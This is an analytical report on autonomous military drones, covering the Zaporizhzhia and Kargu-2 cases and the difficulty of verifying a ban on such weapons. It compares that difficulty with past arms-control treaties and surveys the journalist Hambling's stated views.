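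Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) gives the most detailed summary. It describes a drone that flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The unencrypted computer memory held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that experts said showed what kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

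The missing antennas are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. They don't show that it chose a target, since a drone can fly to a fixed location without a radio, as did the ones that attacked Russian forces in Syria in 2018. The code is the important evidence, but the only public account of what it contained comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. The newspaper's reporters photographed computers inside two similar drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

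The drone was also less independent than the headlines imply. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) explains that operators had sent it to that gas station, where it was supposed to pick out a target by itself, probably a propane tank. It failed to get around a building and blew up nearby. By Gisel's definition it probably still counts as an autonomous weapon, because no person selected the tank. But a person had decided to attack a gas station in a city, which put civilians in danger however the drone was guided. A pilot might have seen the people and turned away, or might have hit the tank and killed more of them.

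Jamming explains why the Russians would want a drone without a radio, but it explains less well why the drone needed to choose its own target. A gas station doesn't move, so an operator could have marked its tank on a photograph before launch. Recognising such tanks in general may have been easier than preparing a picture of each one, especially for the waves of drones Russia was sending at the city.

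The computer inside was a Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed this from the newspaper's photographs. It said it doesn't sell the part in Russia, but that resellers offer it widely and it can't trace each one. This is a problem for Tegmark's idea that a ban would make drone companies vet their large customers, because a buyer can collect the computers a few at a time from many shops. In August Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding another Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile. Its markings dated it to March 2025, well after Western countries had restricted such exports to Russia.

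## Verification and what Hambling says about a ban

The third objection to a ban is that nobody could verify whether states were keeping to it. Investigators could learn something from the Zaporizhzhia drone because it had no antenna and its memory was unencrypted. The builders of the next one could encrypt the memory and fit an unconnected antenna.

Autonomy is mostly software, so it is easier to hide than uranium enrichment for nuclear weapons, which requires halls full of centrifuges. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, writes that autonomy "might be just a setting" on a drone that a person otherwise controls. For example, if a drone finds a truck and asks its operator for permission to attack, a programmer could remove the request and turn the drone into an autonomous weapon with the same camera, chip and warhead. This would not change the drone's range or payload,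 which are features that, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*, arms control agreements often restrict.

Reading a drone's software would not help inspectors much. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, expects armies to refuse such an intrusive inspection. Even if an army allowed it and the inspectors found nothing, the army could load a different version soon afterwards. Altmann concludes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that nobody can confirm in advance that an armed drone is unable to attack autonomously. He still supports a ban because he thinks inspectors should check something else.

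### The Kargu-2 in Libya

It can be just as hard to tell afterwards what a drone did. The Turkish state-owned company STM makes the Kargu-2, a quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. In March 2020 forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. A UN panel of experts described the retreat a year later in a report on the war. Rešlová reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the Red Cross's online casebook.

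The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating soldiers. The operators had programmed the autonomous systems to attack "without requiring data connectivity", which the panel called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

These sentences prove less than they seem to. The "or" makes it unclear which weapon attacked whom, and a drone that doesn't require a radio link may still have had one. Even without a link, a drone with terminal guidance can finish attacking a target that a person chose. The word "find" is the best evidence for autonomy, because a drone that already had a target wouldn't need to find one.

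The panel also didn't say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. James Vincent of The Verge, whose article Rešlová also reprints, took the panel to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties". In the panel's paragraph, those words describe Haftar's Pantsir anti-aircraft missile systems.

Hambling and Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, were the first to report on the passage, according to UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*. Both reported it cautiously. The headline of Hambling's May 2021 story for New Scientist was only that drones "may have" attacked people autonomously. Kallenborn wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by the American public radio station WRVO (2021), that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be a historic first. He told The Verge that the panel's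 wording "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to find targets. But he conceded, in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), that Libya was not a "particularly spectacular or even clear example" of autonomous weapons in use.

STM's chief executive denied that the drones attacked autonomously and said that an operator has to press a button, EurAsian Times reported. But ICRC's *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023) notes that before the UN report the company had promoted "both autonomous and manual modes". STM had also said that the drone's machine learning could handle targets such as vehicles and people. A company has reason to exaggerate its product's autonomy to customers and to play it down after a UN report has led to headlines about killer robots, so neither account is strong evidence by itself.

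Turkish officials made similar denials, but their accounts differ on whether the drones fly to the target autonomously. Unnamed military sources said that they did and that operators then decided whether to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). Ismail Demir, who ran Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that a person controls the flight as well as the strike. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he added that Turkey could field the autonomous capability if it wanted to.

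Nobody outside the armies involved could check any of this. Someone watching from the ground can't see whether a drone has a radio link. Howitzers and long-range missiles were firing in the same battle, so a body beside the road wouldn't show which weapon had killed the person. Flight logs and the operators' video might settle the question, but the forces that flew the drones would hold them. More than two years after the report, Weber (2023) noted in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* that nobody had confirmed the panel's statement.

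Part of the dispute was about what counts as an autonomous weapon. Ulrike Franke, a drone expert, said on Twitter that armies had used similar weapons for a while but that the UN panel's label for them was new, Middle East Eye reported. Israel developed the Harpy in the 1980s. It can circle for up to nine hours, looking for the signal of an air-defence radar, and then dive onto the radar. If that counts as an autonomous weapon, the Kargu-2 wasn't the first. UNIDIR guessed that the Kargu-2s could pick out moving objects but do little else by themselves, and were "probably not quite killer robots". A treaty would have to say whether it covers such a drone before any inspector could check it.

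### Checking attacks instead of drones

Altmann would have inspectors check how armies carry out attacks. Under his scheme, a treaty would require an accountable person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and the army would have to be able to prove it:

1. During each attack, the army records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls.
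2. A computer turns the recording into a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the original. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the recording.
3. The army gives the codes to an international inspectorate and keeps the recordings, so it reveals nothing useful to its enemy.
4. Months later, the inspectorate asks for the recordings of certain attacks and computes the codes again. If they match, nobody has altered the recordings.

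The inspectorate wouldn't need to check every attack. Suppose an army makes 10,000 drone attacks, 200 of them autonomous, and inspectors choose 100 at random. The chance that they pick at least one autonomous attack is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

But this assumes that the army has registered all 10,000 attacks. An army that wanted to cheat could leave the 200 off the list. The inspectors would then depend on somebody reporting an attack that has no matching record, and they would have to work out whose drone it was. That could be hopeless in a war like Ukraine's, where each side has fielded more than a million drones.

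Jamming also complicates verification, because the scheme shows that a person was in control partly by having the drone and the operator's console exchange codes at the time of the attack. A drone that has lost its link can't exchange codes, even if a person chose its target and the attack was legal. The console could still prove that the operator had marked a truck, but not that the drone hit that truck. Altmann acknowledges that drones which destroy themselves in the attack need different rules, which nobody has fully worked out.

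Kallenborn relies more on wreckage and the behavior of drones. Having no means of receiving commands is strong evidence that a drone acted alone, while one without a chip suited to AI probably did not. If hundreds of drones respond to events within seconds, they are unlikely to have a pilot each. He admits that armies can encrypt the software or make drones destroy themselves, and that his approach would not deter every violation. It would work best against large-scale use, because an army that launches thousands of autonomous drones will lose some of them intact.

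Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that when a mission is jammed, nobody can establish what the drone detected, so a court can rarely prove that a commander intended a particular death. He wants obligations on the states that use such weapons and liability for the companies that build them. That would make verification somewhat easier, because investigators would need to show only that a country's drone selected the target, not what its commander intended.

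Another reply is to narrow the ban. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, along with any whose effects their users can't predict, and limit the rest to military objects and to places without civilians. The software problem remains, since a programmer can add "person" to a list of targets as easily as remove a request for permission. But investigators would have more evidence they could use, because it is easier to establish that a drone blew up at a gas station in a city than what it was programmed to target. If they could also show that the drone in the Zaporizhzhia attack had chosen its own target, the attack would have broken the proposed limits, even though that target was probably a propane tank.

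The Red Cross also said in 2021 that its proposals matched how armies were already using autonomous weapons. Armies have less reason to break rules that require them to change little. If the reports of the Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar are right, the test suggests that the proposals no longer match military practice as closely.

### Chemical weapons, landmines and blinding lasers

States have banned weapons before with very different amounts of checking, and the results don't depend only on the checking.

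The ban on chemical weapons, in force since 1997, has the most verification. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, visits factories and stockpiles, and Altmann names it as a model. By July 2023 it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. But Syria joined in 2013, gave up the weapons it had declared, and went on using others. In 2017 investigators from the UN and the inspectorate concluded that the Syrian government had released sarin, a nerve agent, at Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The inspectors had proved the cheating but not prevented it, and the proof didn't lead to a united response. Drone inspectors would find cheating harder to prove, because sarin leaves traces in soil and blood, while a victim's body wouldn't show which software setting a drone had used.

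Conor Fortune reports in *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hoped from the start to build on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. The 1997 landmine treaty has no permanent inspectorate. Members report on their own stocks and have destroyed more than 50 million mines. The stigma against mines seems to have affected countries that didn't join, too. The United States never joined, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War.

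Some members of the mine ban treaty cheated, including Yemen, which admitted in 2013 that its forces had laid mines two years earlier. More seriously, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the treaty, and Ukraine said it was suspending its obligations. In 2024, the United States had agreed to send Ukraine mines. Better inspections would not have kept these countries in the treaty, because they wanted mines out of fear of a Russian invasion. They might want autonomous drones for the same reason.

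Blinding lasers are the closest technical match. In 1995 states added a protocol to the CCW that bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it has no inspectors. Legal lasers for measuring distance or dazzling a driver can also damage eyes, so whether a laser is banned depends partly on what its designers intended. Even so, there is no confirmed case of an army using a banned laser in battle since then, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined the protocol. This shows that a ban can hold without verification. It is weaker evidence that a ban on autonomous drones would hold, because armies could do without blinding lasers: they had other ways to disable an enemy soldier, and the protocol still allowed rangefinders and dazzlers.

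A ban on autonomous weapons that hunt people might work about as well as the laser protocol if armies could still use terminal guidance and autonomous attacks on vehicles. A ban on all autonomous weapons would require armies to give up more, and would probably come under the same strain as the landmine treaty when a member felt threatened.

Neither outcome requires states to control the software. Stuart Russell, who wants a ban, has written that there is no practical way to stop the code from spreading once someone has adapted a civilian drone to kill. Russell (2022) instead asks states to stop armed groups from turning civilian products into very large numbers of weapons. A treaty could achieve that even if a single autonomous attack still happened somewhere.

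### Hambling's statements from 2015 to 2026

Hambling has written a great deal about what these weapons can do and very little about whether to outlaw them. These are the remarks, in his own words or in summary, that come nearest to the subject:

- 2015: *Swarm Troopers* contains one short paragraph on outlawing killer robots, and ends by asking who will control the swarms.
- 2018: In *Change in the Air*, he writes that the technology for fully autonomous armed drones exists and is spreading, and that people are still discussing its law and ethics.
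- November 2020: He tells an interviewer that "there are arguments" for legally counting very large armed swarms as weapons of mass destruction and controlling them accordingly.
- March 2021: He writes in Forbes that human oversight may become optional "for some".
- Later in 2021: In *'If Human, Kill'*, also for Forbes, he comments that legal controls "can only help", although much of the technology is already public or in the hands of big companies.

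The last of these is Hambling's only assessment of legal controls. It is favourable, but brief and general. "Legal controls" could mean a treaty, export rules or a national law, and he didn't say which weapons they should cover. In the 2020 interview he was repeating other people's arguments, though he seemed to find them reasonable.

The more definite opinions in his reporting, such as Max Tegmark's on stigma, come from the people he interviewed. The phrase "logical and inevitable" was Mykhailo Fedorov's, not Hambling's.

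Hambling's book was mainly a forecast of the price and number of drones, but his coverage of Ukraine turned to how soldiers were using them. By 17 October 2023 he had published a Forbes story, which Weber cites, headlined "Ukraine’s AI Drones Seek And Attack Russian Forces Without Human Oversight". His later reports, such as the one Euromaidan Press summarised, were more cautious about how well the drones performed.

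Some of Hambling's other views hardly changed. In 2020 he expected a single operator to direct a thousand drones, and he later told Forces News much the same about AI swarms. He has consistently traced the technology to cheap consumer electronics and held that armies may loosen human control when it suits them. That forecast is compatible with wanting a law to restrain armies.

A limited search of *Swarm Troopers*, Hambling's interviews and his articles for Forbes, New Scientist, WIRED and Popular Mechanics found no opinion from him on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In the 2020 interview he attributed the film *Slaughterbots* to "the campaign against autonomous weapons" and explained its warning without saying whether he agreed with the campaigners' demands. The search also found nothing from him on the Geneva talks, including their failure in November 2026, or on the Red Cross's proposal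 to treat people and objects differently. His 2021 remark about legal controls is the latest comment the search found from him on whether to ban these weapons.
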